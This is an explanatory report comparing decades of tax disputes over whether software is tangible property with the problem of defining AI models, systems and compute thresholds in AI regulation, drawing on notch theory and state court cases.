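# What tax law's disputes over software show about defining AI in regulation

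## Background: why taxes and AI laws need a boundary

A scope rule is the part of a law that decides which products, activities or firms the law covers. Examples include the term "AI system" in a statute that puts safety duties on sellers of such systems, and the phrase "tangible personal property" in most US sales tax laws, which means movable things that a person can see, weigh, measure, feel or touch. These rules usually go unnoticed because it is obvious whether something like a chair or a haircut is a tangible thing. Software has been an exception for more than fifty years. Tax officials and courts have treated it as a thing, as part of a machine, as a licence and as a service, each with different tax consequences. Legislators writing laws for artificial intelligence (AI) also have to define a product that changes form easily, so this report examines how the tax definitions worked for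 software.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and from when. Nearly all the disputes over software have concerned the "what". A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. A definition can be both, as when a statute defines AI as any system able to achieve goals in the world. Schuett observes that this covers game-playing programs, which clearly need no regulation. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal, even though regulators should worry about such a car.

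Schuett adds some practical requirements, including that people can tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition, and can do so with little effort from information they normally have. These can conflict with the first two, since a definition might match a law's purpose perfectly and still be useless because no official could apply it.

### The taxes that needed an answer

Applying several taxes required deciding what software is. Sellers collect sales tax from customers as a percentage of the price of most goods and some listed services. It makes up over 33 per cent of state tax collections, according to the Census Bureau figure in Streamlined Sales Tax's *FAQs About Streamlined*. Buyers owe use tax when they acquire taxable goods without paying sales tax, typically from another state. Property tax is charged each year on the value of what a person or firm owns, which in many states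 includes business equipment as well as land. The investment tax credit, which Congress enacted in 1962 and repealed in 1986, reduced the federal income tax of businesses that bought tangible equipment. Customs duty is charged on goods that cross a border, usually as a percentage of their value.

Whether a taxpayer argued that software was tangible or intangible depended on the tax. A bank that owned a costly program wanted it treated as intangible for sales or property tax, but wanted the same program treated as tangible when it claimed the credit.

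### Why software fitted none of the old categories

States began to adopt sales taxes in the 1930s and 1940s. As Lipin (2024) points out in *A Primer on the Taxation of Custom Software*, nobody could then foresee that a tax on tangible property would have to deal with software. A drafter in 1935 could assume that the valuable thing and the physical thing were the same, but a program is separate from the disc that carries it. The seller hands over a cheap disc, keeps the original program, and can make another copy for the next customer at almost no cost.

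A 1984 international decision allowed countries to charge customs duty on imported software based only on the value of the tape or disc, excluding the value of the program on it. Thirty years later, Uruguay asked the other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to update the decision. Baker McKenzie's *WTO Committee on Customs Valuation looks to update decision on valuation* (2014) records Uruguay's complaint that customs might value software at $5 on a CD-ROM and the same software at $1,000 on a USB key. A 2021 WTO presentation lists software that arrives without a physical carrier among the valuation issues that electronic trade raises.

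US states have disagreed about whether to tax software delivered electronically. Nguyen and Maine (2012) found in *Taxing Facebook Code* that some states taxed a standard program however it reached the buyer, while others, including Virginia and Florida, taxed a copy bought in a shop but exempted a download. Under the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which gives a group of states common definitions, prewritten software is tangible personal property but products transferred electronically are not, according to slides by TTARA (2023), a Texas taxpayers' association. A downloaded program is therefore tangible, while a downloaded song is not. Arizona has gone further by ruling that data on an electronic spreadsheet is tangible personal property, according to a list of state guidance from the Multistate Tax Commission, through which state tax agencies coordinate.

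Software is also sold as part of machines. A factory that buys a computer-controlled lathe pays one price for metal and code together, and no invoice shows how much of the price was for the code. How a company buys software can affect how quickly it deducts the cost under the federal rules for depreciation, the yearly deduction for the cost of business assets. As Nguyen and Maine described the rules in 2012, a company that bought a program inside a computer, at one undivided price, deducted its cost on the computer's favourable schedule. If the company bought the program separately, the ordinary period was three years. If it acquired a custom-made program as part of buying a whole business, the period was fifteen years.

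State tax agencies tried to settle disputes over software by distinguishing canned from custom programs. Canned (or prewritten) software is a standard program made for sale to many customers, and custom software is written to one customer's specifications. The Multistate Tax Commission's guideline *Applicability of Sales and/or Use Tax to Sales of Computer Software* (1988) reasons that a customer who orders a custom program is buying a person's services, with the finished program only the means of delivering them, while a customer who buys a program such as Lotus 1-2-3 or WordPerfect is buying a product. The Commission had found that states sometimes reached different conclusions on the same facts, and it hoped to make their treatment uniform.

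The distinction between custom and canned software still governs most state sales taxes. Lipin counts thirteen states and the District of Columbia that do not exempt custom software in the ordinary way; most of the others do. Under the 1988 guideline, a program can be custom for its first buyer and canned for every later one. The label depends on the history of the sale as well as on the software, so an auditor who examined only the code could not always tell which tax treatment was right.

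Tax treatment also depends on the form of the deal. A customer may buy a program outright, with the right to copy, alter and resell it. More often the customer takes a licence, which is permission to use a copy on stated terms while the developer remains the owner. For federal income tax, a developer has sold a program only if it transfers all substantial rights in it, and anything less is a licence. State sales tax often treats an ordinary licence as a sale, so the same transaction can be classified differently under the two taxes.

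With software as a service (SaaS), the customer pays to use a program through a browser while it runs on the provider's computers, so the customer receives no copy. When Nguyen and Maine surveyed the field, some states reasoned that customers who could control the program had "constructive possession" of it and owed tax as if they had bought it. Others taxed SaaS as data processing, and the great majority had not ruled.

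### Categories and numbers in AI laws

AI laws use two kinds of boundary. A category boundary applies the law to whatever fits a description, such as "AI system". A numerical boundary applies it when a measured quantity passes a set figure. The quantity is usually training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, though some legislators have used a developer's revenue or the cost of development. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act and measures from California, New York and Michigan as examples of rules that depend on cost or compute. The EU Act uses both kinds of boundary.

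The category also needs a distinction between a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the plan by which those numbers combine). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In a chatbot, the large file of numbers is the model, and the system also includes the website, the content filter and the standing instructions. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission has applied it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and concludes that an agent will usually count as a system because it usually has some interface.

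The boundary between an AI model and an AI system determines a provider's duties under the EU AI Act, which differ for models and systems. It also determines who is held responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the maker of the underlying model because the parts they had added led the model to produce the material. In a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of a model. They found many of the definitions ambiguous about where a model ends and a system begins.

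A boundary based on a number, such as the amount of compute used in training, seems to avoid these problems. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. For most language models, a short formula gives the total.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, which makes four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, works the sum for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

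6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The formula is a fairly close approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a fuller calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters count, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. A second method, which requires no knowledge of the model's design, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method, with a 30 per cent margin of error.

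Regulators like compute as a measure for practical reasons. Erben and colleagues note that developers can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders can check it, and that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and cost. But it is still a proxy for what regulators care about, and Erben and colleagues also report that its link to ability has weakened as developers have found other ways to improve their models.

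Using a number does not remove the need for categories, because somebody must still decide what to count. Suppose a developer has one model generate 100 practice examples and trains another on the best ten. If those examples are not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the computing behind all 100. It does not count failed experiments, or the training of a large "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate. Now suppose a developer joins ten finished models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10²⁵, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 10²⁶. The totals differ tenfold because the two methods count different things. Uruguay's complaint about the USB key raised the same problem,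 because the dispute was over what the customs duty percentage applied to.

### An argument by analogy

Drawing lessons for AI law from tax law is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is good if the same mechanism is at work in both fields. A shared vocabulary of software and definitions is not enough. The most plausible mechanism begins when a law puts a burden on a product feature that makers can easily change without affecting anything the legislature cared about, as when a seller replaces a disc with a download. Makers then change the feature, officials rewrite the rule, and the boundary ends up somewhere its drafters did not intend.

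The analogy with software taxes would be stronger if courts or regulators gave opposite answers about the same AI product, if officials redrafted a definition because they could not apply it, or if companies altered a design or contract after a rule appeared and had no other reason to. It would be weaker if developers could easily cross a legal line but did not, or if changing the feature that defines the line meant giving up something they valued. Training compute may be such a feature. A software seller loses nothing by giving up discs, whereas a developer who halves the compute used to train a model will, other things being equal, have a worse model.

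The tax evidence is also biased, because court reports cover disputes and contain little about boundaries that everyone accepts. According to Nguyen and Maine, by 2012 every state with a sales tax treated canned software as tangible property, though some still exempted downloads. At least one question that had once divided the courts was therefore largely settled, and someone who read only the cases would be too pessimistic about drawing such boundaries.

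AI laws have a short record. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until August 2026. Erben and colleagues' warning that a careless definition of compute could influence how companies organise their training is therefore a forecast. An older case provides more direct evidence. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, answered privacy regulators by arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. It went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is much stronger evidence that a company will try to divide its product along a convenient line than that doing so works.

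## What theory predicts when a law draws a line

A company that divides its product along a legal line, as Clearview tried to do, is responding to an incentive. Economists and tax lawyers have worked out in some detail where such incentives come from and how firms are likely to respond. Most of them assume the law will draw a line, though a legislature can instead state a general aim and leave officials to decide each case.

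### Deciding in advance or case by case

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this choice as a question of cost. Officials settle the content of a rule, such as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court settles the content afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because somebody must investigate the likely cases beforehand, but a standard costs more to use, because every firm has to pay for advice on what a court might decide and the court then has to work out the answer.

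Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often the question arises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 per case. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start and saves $9,000 a case, so it becomes cheaper after 100 cases. Sales tax on software comes up in millions of transactions, which favours a rule. A duty that affects a handful of AI developers may never come up 100 times. If the product changes so much that the legislature must rewrite the rule, the legislature pays the $1 million again and the count of cases starts over.

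Critics often fault rules for covering too much or too little. Kaplow separates that complaint from the question of when a law's content is decided, since a rule can have as many exceptions as a drafter is willing to work out, and a standard can be crude. The distinction is sound as far as it goes, but a drafter can add detail only about products that somebody can imagine, which in 1935 did not include downloads. Kaplow also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, which is doubtful where developers know far more about their systems than the regulator does.

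Tax authorities also have options in between. *Walking a Fine Line*, an article on how they draw lines in legal grey areas, lists rulemaking, adjudication, private letter rulings (written answers to one taxpayer about a particular transaction) and licensing.

### Where to put the line

If the legislature does want a line, the usual way to place it is to ask what the words mean, such as what a corporation, a debt or a tangible thing really is. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, calls this approach platonic and argues that it fails because the words are least clear at the boundary and their meaning is unrelated to the purposes of a tax system.

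The main example is the old American test for whether a business was a corporation, taxed at two levels, or a partnership, taxed at one. Officials looked for four features thought typical of corporations, including central management and unlimited life, and treated a business with three of them as a corporation. Lawyers soon learned to remove a feature on paper. A business lacked unlimited life if a member's death or bankruptcy would dissolve it, so lawyers wrote that rule into its founding documents, and the members could agree among themselves to keep the business going anyway. The Treasury dropped the four features in its 1996 "check-the-box" regulations. Broadly, a business now counted as a corporation if the public could trade its shares, a feature that is harder to give up.

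An attempt to define debt went worse. Companies can deduct the interest they pay to lenders but not the dividends they pay to shareholders, so they want their securities to count as debt. In 1969 Congress gave the Treasury power to define the term, and in 1980 the Treasury proposed regulations. Investment bankers quickly designed a security that met the new definition, even though no court would previously have called it debt. The Treasury withdrew the regulations before they took effect.

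Weisbach would instead place lines according to their efficiency. A tax is inefficient to the extent that people lose more than the government collects, which happens when they change their behaviour to avoid it. Suppose wheat and barley both sell for $1 a bushel and people buy 100 bushels of each. A 30 per cent tax on wheat alone would raise $30 if people kept buying the same amount. If they cut their wheat to 50 bushels and spent the rest of their money on barley, it would raise $15. The buyers would lose more than $15, because they would also have replaced some of their wheat with barley, which they wanted less.

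A legislature should generally tax close substitutes alike. A tax on butter drives fewer people to margarine if margarine is taxed too. Weisbach imagines a continuous range of transactions between two cases whose tax treatment everyone accepts, such as selling an asset and keeping it. A transaction in the middle should get the same treatment as whichever of the two it could more easily replace. But a high tax on something buyers would readily give up altogether does a lot of damage, whatever its closest substitute is.

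Applied to software, this reasoning would put a program on a disc and the same program as a download on the same side of the line, whatever "tangible" means. It is less helpful in deciding where to put SaaS, which competes both with downloads and with hiring a firm to do the whole job. Wherever the line goes, it will separate two things that some customers regard as interchangeable. Weisbach accepts this and asks only where the separation does the least harm.

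Weisbach illustrates the comparison with ten similar businesses, each of which would owe $100 if it counted as a corporation. If the law draws the line at public trading, six would count, but one restructures to avoid the tax, so the government collects $500. Under the four-feature test, all ten would count, but four restructure, so the government collects $600. The wider test would raise $500 more if all ten paid, but it raises only $100 more, which suggests that most of its effect is to make businesses restructure.

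The conclusion depends on how much businesses spend to avoid each line, and a line can be too hard to avoid. In another version, the one business that avoids the public-trading line spends $99 to do so, while the four that avoid the four-feature test spend $20 each, or $80 in total. Businesses therefore waste more under the public-trading line, which is harder to avoid, and the four-feature test still raises more money.

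Two assumptions limit the argument. Weisbach's *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000) assumes that policymakers can usually move a line but cannot abolish the categories on either side of it. The argument also assumes that the decision belongs to Congress or to an agency with real discretion. A judge who must decide whether a program is "tangible personal property" has to interpret the statute's words, and may have no authority to ask which answer would distort the market least.

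### The gap above a threshold

Even a well-placed line leaves a jump between its two sides, which economists call a notch. Shaviro (2010) gives the example of a 10 per cent tax on the entire income of anyone earning $100,000 or more. Earning one more cent, from $99,999.99 to $100,000, would cost a person $10,000 in tax. Shaviro concedes that this sounds silly, but points out that the American "gas guzzler" tax on car makers has a somewhat similar structure.

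Shaviro was discussing work by the economist Joel Slemrod, whose survey *Buenas notches* later appeared in a 2013 special edition of the *eJournal of Tax Research*. Slemrod classifies tax notches and notes that private businesses create them too, as when a bulk discount makes eleven items cost less than ten.

An invented example shows what a notch does. A town charges a flat $10,000 a year to every shop with sales above $1 million. Each shop makes 20 cents of profit on a dollar of sales and can stop selling at any time. A shop that could sell $1,030,000 would make $206,000 before the tax and $196,000 after it. It would make $200,000 by stopping at exactly $1 million, so it closes early. A shop that could sell $1,080,000 makes $206,000 after the tax, so it stays open. The two choices are equally profitable at $1,050,000, where the extra $50,000 of sales earns just enough to pay the tax. No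 shop that maximizes its profit will end the year with sales between $1 million and $1,050,000.

width of the empty range = fixed cost of the duty ÷ gain from each extra unit

The same calculation applies to AI. In this made-up example, a law puts safety duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and complying costs $10 million per model. Each extra 10²⁴ FLOP is worth $2 million to the developer after paying for chips and electricity. A developer planning a run of 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would gain $6 million from exceeding the threshold, less than the cost of complying, so it cuts the run to 5 × 10²⁵. A developer planning 5.8 × 10²⁵ would gain $16 million, so it complies. No developer trains a model with between 5 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the extra compute is worth less than $10 million.

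| Illustrative duty | Fixed cost | Range that no firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Shop tax above $1 million of sales | $10,000 | $1.00 million to $1.05 million |
| | $20,000 | $1.00 million to $1.10 million |
| | $40,000 | $1.00 million to $1.20 million |
| Safety duties above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $10 million | 5.0 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| | $20 million | 5.0 to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| | $40 million | 5.0 to 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

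In both cases the range grows in proportion to the cost, because each extra unit of compute is assumed to be worth as much as the one before. That might be true of a developer that has run out of chips. A developer with a free choice would stop at about the point where more training was no longer worth buying, so it would lose very little by cutting the last few operations. Suppose its loss grows with the square of the cut: $100,000 for a cut of 10²⁴ FLOP, $400,000 for twice that, and $10 million for a cut of 10²⁵. The $10 million duty then empties the range up to 6 × 10²⁵, which is twice as wide as before, and a duty of only $2.5 million empties it up to 5.5 × 10²⁵. On these assumptions even cheap duties affect firms near the line, but the cost has to quadruple for the range to double.

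Real data would be messier, because the narrowest compute range in the table is only 10 per cent wide, much less than the European Commission's 30 per cent margin of error. Errors of that size could fill the range with developers who had misjudged their compute, or who claimed they had.

The town could get rid of the empty range by phasing in the tax, charging 10 cents for each dollar of sales over $1 million until the bill reached $10,000. A shop would then keep at least 10 cents of every extra dollar and never gain by closing early. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) compares sliding scales like this one with the sharp lines common in law. A sliding scale suits taxes better than some other duties. A legislature can require more tests as compute rises, but a duty to report serious accidents is harder to scale because a developer either reports an accident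 or does not.

### Products as bundles of features

A shop's sales are one number, whereas a legal definition of a product usually depends on features. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, therefore treat each product as a bundle of characteristics that buyers value, such as a car's carrying capacity and its style. The law taxes the product at a low rate if one characteristic, c, stays within a limit, and at a high rate if it goes over:

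tax = low rate × price before tax, if c ≤ limit

tax = high rate × price before tax, if c > limit

Buyers who want little of that characteristic choose as they did before. Those who want a great deal of it pay the high rate, though they may spend less. Buyers who would have chosen a product somewhat above the limit now choose one exactly at it. Those who wanted only slightly more than the limit give up very little and save the whole difference in tax. These buyers' move to the limit leaves a gap just above it, like the empty range in the shop example.

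When buyers switch to products on the lower-taxed side of a line, manufacturers design products to fit there. Gillitzer and colleagues use the term "tax-driven product innovation" for goods that exist only because of where a line falls, such as the 17.9-inch arrows that American makers sold when a tax began at 18 inches, or a three-wheeled Indonesian motorcycle with benches for eight passengers. Their model also implies that some products people would have liked disappear because they fall just on the higher-taxed side.

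Drawing a line can still be good policy. Gillitzer and colleagues show that a government able to set a separate rate for every possible product should replace the jump in tax at the line with a gradual rise. If it has only two rates, some jump is generally better than taxing everything the same, because spending on one side of the line will usually respond more to tax than spending on the other. Other things being equal, the best place for the line is where few buyers would switch products to avoid the higher rate, perhaps at a combination of features that hardly anyone wants. They also cite earlier work in which exempting small firms is the best policy because each firm in the system costs something to administer, which is one argument for a revenue threshold in an AI law.

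The model is about raising money, but the paper also applies it to pollution. If a government cannot measure what each car emits, it might tax cars with engines above a certain size. Some drivers will then buy cars with engines just under the limit. The government partly wanted this change, since smaller engines tend to pollute less, whereas making an arrow a tenth of an inch shorter benefits only its maker. A compute threshold could resemble either case. If a developer trims its training run to stay below the line, the public is safer only if the extra compute would have made the model more dangerous.

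Gillitzer and colleagues make two simplifications that matter for AI. First, they let firms repackage features using existing technology, but leave out any effect of the tax on technology itself. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover developers below a compute threshold, who have a reason to look for methods that get more ability from the same compute. Second, they assume that each buyer purchases only one product, because a buyer who could combine several might avoid the tax. Developers can combine AI models, as in the example of ten joined into one.

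### What firms and courts should do if the theory is right

When a law draws its line at a quantity, the theory predicts more cases just below the line, and fewer just above it, than the pattern further away would suggest. A smooth spread across the line would count against the theory, or would mean that the duty is too light to be worth avoiding or that firms cannot control the quantity.

Theory also predicts that firms will redesign whatever is cheap to change, such as a program's disc or the wording of a contract, and change much less of what customers pay for. This is hard to test because a seller may have switched to downloads to save on postage. A change would be better evidence if it happened only in the states that taxed discs, or if it made the product slightly worse.

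Lawsuits should concentrate on products that mix two legal categories. Weisbach observes that ordinary voting shares are plainly equity and a short-term loan with regular payments is plainly debt, while the court decisions on securities between them have been called a "jungle". The software equivalents would be a lathe sold with its code at one price, or a standard program that the seller has altered for one customer. A lawsuit is also worthwhile only if the difference in tax is large enough to cover the legal fees, so a shortage of cases about a mixed product might only mean that little money was at stake.

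Theory cannot predict how large any of these effects will be. Their size depends on how readily buyers and firms switch, which economists measure as an elasticity, and Gillitzer and colleagues call such figures notoriously hard to estimate precisely. Notches make the problem worse. For an ordinary income tax, economists can often estimate the harm done by a higher rate from one elasticity, the amount by which reported income falls. Lockwood (2020), in *Malas notches*, shows that this shortcut fails at a notch. Raising the rate above the line leads more people to stop just below it, and the government loses the whole jump in tax on each of them, so the calculation needs a correction that the elasticity alone does not provide.

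## Court cases on whether software is taxable property

In 1966 Universal Computer Associates paid IBM $289,836 for a computer and its programs at one undivided price, the kind of mixture that in theory should end in court. The programs came on two sets of computer-readable punched cards. One held IBM's standard program for that machine, which Universal could use but not pass on. The other held a tax program that staff of both companies had written at an estimated cost of $106,000, and Universal owned it outright. The District of Columbia, which taxed personal property under a 1922 statute, argued that the cards were taxable along with the machine.

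The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *District of Columbia v. Universal Computer Associates Inc* (1972). Once an operator had fed the cards into the computer, Universal could have stored them, returned them to IBM or destroyed them without affecting how the computer worked. The judges concluded that what stayed in the machine was "knowledge", which a property tax could hardly reach. They compared the cards to the mats from which newspapers printed comic strips. The same court had held in 1954 that a newspaper buying a mat was paying for the artist's work, because the mat was worth almost nothing.

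The judges then had to decide how much of the price was for the machine. Some testimony was that hardware usually made up only 10 or 20 per cent of a system's price, while other testimony was that software made up no more than 50 or 55 per cent, even in the costliest cases. The taxable value could therefore have been anything from $29,000 to about $145,000. The court approved an even split, which gave the District the top of that range, and remarked that King Solomon had done no better. The judges had thought the legal question clear, but they set the amount of tax by little more than a guess.

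### Software as knowledge

Four years later the Supreme Court of Tennessee applied the same idea to sales tax in *Commerce Union Bank v. Tidwell* (1976). A bank had bought programs costing from $700 to almost $60,000. A program took up to 6,000 cards, which cost about $1.30 a thousand, so even a large program's cards cost less than $8. Tennessee taxed sales of tangible personal property, and the bank argued that the cards were tangible personal property but the programs it had paid for were not.

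The state replied that a program on tape was like a film or a phonograph record, both of which were taxable. It had a strong precedent from 1948, when the same court refused to separate a film from its contents, reasoning that almost everything on sale combines an idea with some matter. A record of the tenor Enrico Caruso contained a few cents' worth of material and sold for perhaps a dollar. If the state could tax only the material, it would collect almost no tax on such goods.

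The court distinguished the bank's programs from a record on two grounds. First, a record was the only practical way to hear Caruso at home, whereas the bank could have received its programs by telephone line or had a programmer enter them by hand. Second, the buyer of a record kept it, whereas the bank destroyed the cards or returned the tapes after loading the programs. The court therefore considered the tape "merely incidental" to a purchase of information.

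Courts in Alabama, Illinois and Missouri adopted this reasoning over the next six years. The Alabama judges added that a program could also enter the state in an employee's mind. But under this argument, whether an object is tangible depends on what other technology exists. If a record is tangible only because its buyer has no alternative, it stops being tangible when somebody starts selling downloads, even though the record hasn't changed. The dissenting judges in Alabama saw part of this problem in 1977, when they pointed out that films could also be sent by telephone line or radio.

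The Tidwell decision was under-inclusive from the state's point of view, and Tennessee's legislature responded by defining software as tangible personal property for sales tax. The first version of that definition was over-inclusive. According to the Tennessee Supreme Court (1986), it also opened the way to taxing programs that a company had written for its own use, and the legislature then revised it.

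### The courts change direction

Two courts broke with the earlier cases in 1983, one day apart. In the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Comptroller of the Treasury v. Equitable Trust Co.* (1983), a bank had paid $35,165 for the use of three standard programs delivered on magnetic tape. The judges rejected the earlier opinions' reasoning point by point. They wrote that a computer's memory holds machine instructions, which are not knowledge in any true sense. They also held that the tax could not depend on whether a program stayed in memory, because then only buyers with small machines would pay it. The bank needed each tape only once, but the judges said this did not matter, since a dress pattern is taxable even if the buyer makes a single dress from it.

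A trade association supporting the bank argued that the bank had bought a licence, which is a legal right and therefore intangible. The court answered that nobody had shown the programs to be under patent or copyright, so once the bank had a complete copy, only its promises in the contract limited what it could do with it. The licence therefore restricted the bank's use of the tape and gave it no rights.

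The judges also doubted the true-object test that the bank wanted them to use, which asks what the customer in a mixed transaction was really buying. Equitable Trust had obviously wanted the program rather than the tape, but Maryland taxed books even though readers buy them for the story. The court was willing to use the test to decide whether a customer had mainly bought goods or services, but not to separate a product from its contents.

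The Supreme Court of Vermont reached the same result in a much shorter opinion, *Chittenden Trust Co. v. King* (1983). A bank had bought a mortgage program for $15,700 on a tape that would have cost about $15 blank, and the state wanted $471 in tax. The court reasoned that the tape was tangible because it could be seen, weighed and touched. The bank could perhaps have avoided the tax by receiving the program over the telephone, but the court based its decision on the transaction that had taken place.

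This approach avoided the problem with Caruso's record, but it made the tax depend on how the program was delivered. The Maryland court conceded that a program sent electronically, with no manuals, might not be taxable. On that view, the Vermont bank owed its $471 only because it chose to receive the program on tape. Legislators later made the question easier for standard programs by naming them in statutes. Vermont eventually defined tangible personal property to include prewritten software, in a list with electricity, water, gas and steam.

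### A telephone company in New Orleans

In 1994 a court had to decide whether a city could tax software delivered on tape and by modem. South Central Bell ran sixteen telephone exchanges in New Orleans, each with its own switching software, which the suppliers sent on magnetic tape. The company also used billing and accounting programs, which an affiliate in another state sent by modem. New Orleans taxed the use of tangible personal property in the city and charged the company $434,603 for using the software. Two lower courts sided with the company.

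In *South Cent. Bell Telephone v. Barthelemy* (1994), the Supreme Court of Louisiana reversed the lower courts. Louisiana's civil code divides property into corporeal things, which have a body, and incorporeal things, such as rights and obligations. Earlier cases had treated "tangible personal property" as another name for corporeal movable property. The judges therefore had to decide whether a program was more like a corporeal thing or a right.

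The court began with how a computer stores a program. A current magnetizes some spots on a tape or disk and leaves others alone, and the machine reads the pattern as ones and zeros. The pattern takes up space and has physical effects. People cannot see it unaided, but the court thought this mattered no more than it does for other things too small to perceive without an instrument. The court wrote that the buyer of a program receives "a certain arrangement of matter" that makes a computer do a job.

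The company objected that it had bought only intellectual property. The court replied that the suppliers had kept the copyright and the company had acquired a copy. Similarly, a person who buys a novel owns the book but not the right to publish it. The telephone exchange ran on the copy, not the copyright. The company's licence did not help its argument either, because it could not use the licence without a copy of the program.

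Once the judges had identified what was being taxed, the method of delivery did not matter. The tapes came to rest in New Orleans when they arrived, and the billing programs did so when the company's computer recorded them. Justice Watson dissented on the billing programs. He would have taxed a program on tape, much as a shop's customer pays tax on the full price of a boxed program, but he did not think the same reasoning applied to data sent over a telephone line. People were already downloading programs from electronic bulletin boards without paying tax.

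The majority's argument is more consistent than earlier ones, but it would leave hardly anything intangible except legal rights, because a song, a photograph or a customer list on a hard disk is also an arrangement of matter. The argument also depends on a copy being stored in the city. The judges expressly left open what would happen if a customer used a program over the telephone without recording it there, which is roughly how cloud services now work.

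The company won on one small point, a $1,560 tax on software maintenance. The city had charged it under a tax on "repairs" to tangible property, but the court held that updating a working program is not a repair because the program isn't broken.

### Louisiana's rule after the decision

Louisiana's sales tax rule had covered only canned software. The Louisiana Department of Revenue and Taxation's *Tax Topics* (1995) announced a new rule that would tax all software, however it reached the buyer, starting that October. Sellers could still exclude charges for services such as training from the tax if they stated them separately.

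In 2002 the legislature reversed half of this by exempting custom software in stages. The state taxed 75 per cent of the price in the first year, then 50 and 25 per cent, and nothing from July 2005, according to the Louisiana Department of Revenue's *State Sales Taxability of Charges for Computer Software Maintenance Agreements* (2004). The 4 per cent tax on a $100,000 custom program fell from $4,000 to $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 and then zero.

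The exemption did not apply to local taxes, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Louisiana custom software now exempt* (2002). South Central Bell had fought over a local tax, so the legislature left the court's ruling in place for that kind of tax. The state exemption did not last. Lipin lists Louisiana in 2024 among the states that tax custom software, citing a 2018 law. The legal nature of a custom program had presumably not changed in 2002 or in 2018, so both changes to the tax look like decisions about revenue.

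### Where canned and custom software meet

The Louisiana judges refused to distinguish canned from custom software, mainly because they considered both the same kind of thing. A practical reason was that the telephone company's programs were standard products that had needed heavy alteration before they would work. The court quoted a treatise warning that the distinction was hard to administer and encouraged sellers to make small changes to avoid tax.

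The distinction between standard and custom software works well enough for programs that are clearly one or the other, but large organisations mostly buy something in between. A hospital or retailer, for example, chooses a standard system, and the seller adapts it to the customer's records, equipment and ways of working.

Most states deal with this by dividing the price. They treat only the modification as custom, and the seller must list the charge for it separately on the invoice. Lipin notes that heavy alteration can also turn a standard program into a custom one, if little more than the original's most basic functions remain. Suppose a seller charges $60,000 for a standard system and $40,000 for adapting it, in a state with a 5 per cent sales tax. These figures are invented, but all three treatments exist.

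| Treatment of the $100,000 sale | Taxable amount | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Seller bills the adaptation separately | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Seller charges one price for everything | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Adaptation turns the whole program into custom software | $0 | $0 |

The customer receives the same program in all three cases. The first two differ only in the paperwork, and the third depends on an official's opinion of how much change is enough.

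Whether custom software work was taxed could depend on how the seller documented the charges. LumiData, a Minnesota company, adapted its software for each retailer that licensed it. It showed that the adaptation often cost more than the software and that customers would not buy one without the other, but its invoices did not list the work separately. In 2014, the court found that each version combined prewritten and custom code, and it held the whole price taxable because nothing in the evidence separated the charges.

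A company wrote software for its own use and later sold it with the rest of its business assets. New York's tax tribunal classified the software as prewritten, even though it was highly specialized, because the statute exempted software designed for a specific purchaser and the company had designed this program for itself.

In *Debugging the (State Tax) Code*, Breslow (2019) attributes part of the trouble to statutes that usually define only custom software and treat everything else as canned, which gives sellers of modified software little help. Breslow adds that companies often think their product is custom when most states would call it canned, and that few programs get the full exemption. The small adaptations that worried the treatise writers therefore seem not to have eroded the distinction, because states look at the separate charge for the changes. This gives sellers a reason to pay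 attention to their invoices instead.

### Alabama moves the line to the invoice

Alabama's supreme court ruled in 1977 that software was intangible. It reversed itself in 1996, in a case about programs sold at Wal-Mart, and quoted the Louisiana court's passage on the arrangement of matter. The state's revenue department then wrote a rule that taxed canned software and exempted custom programming.

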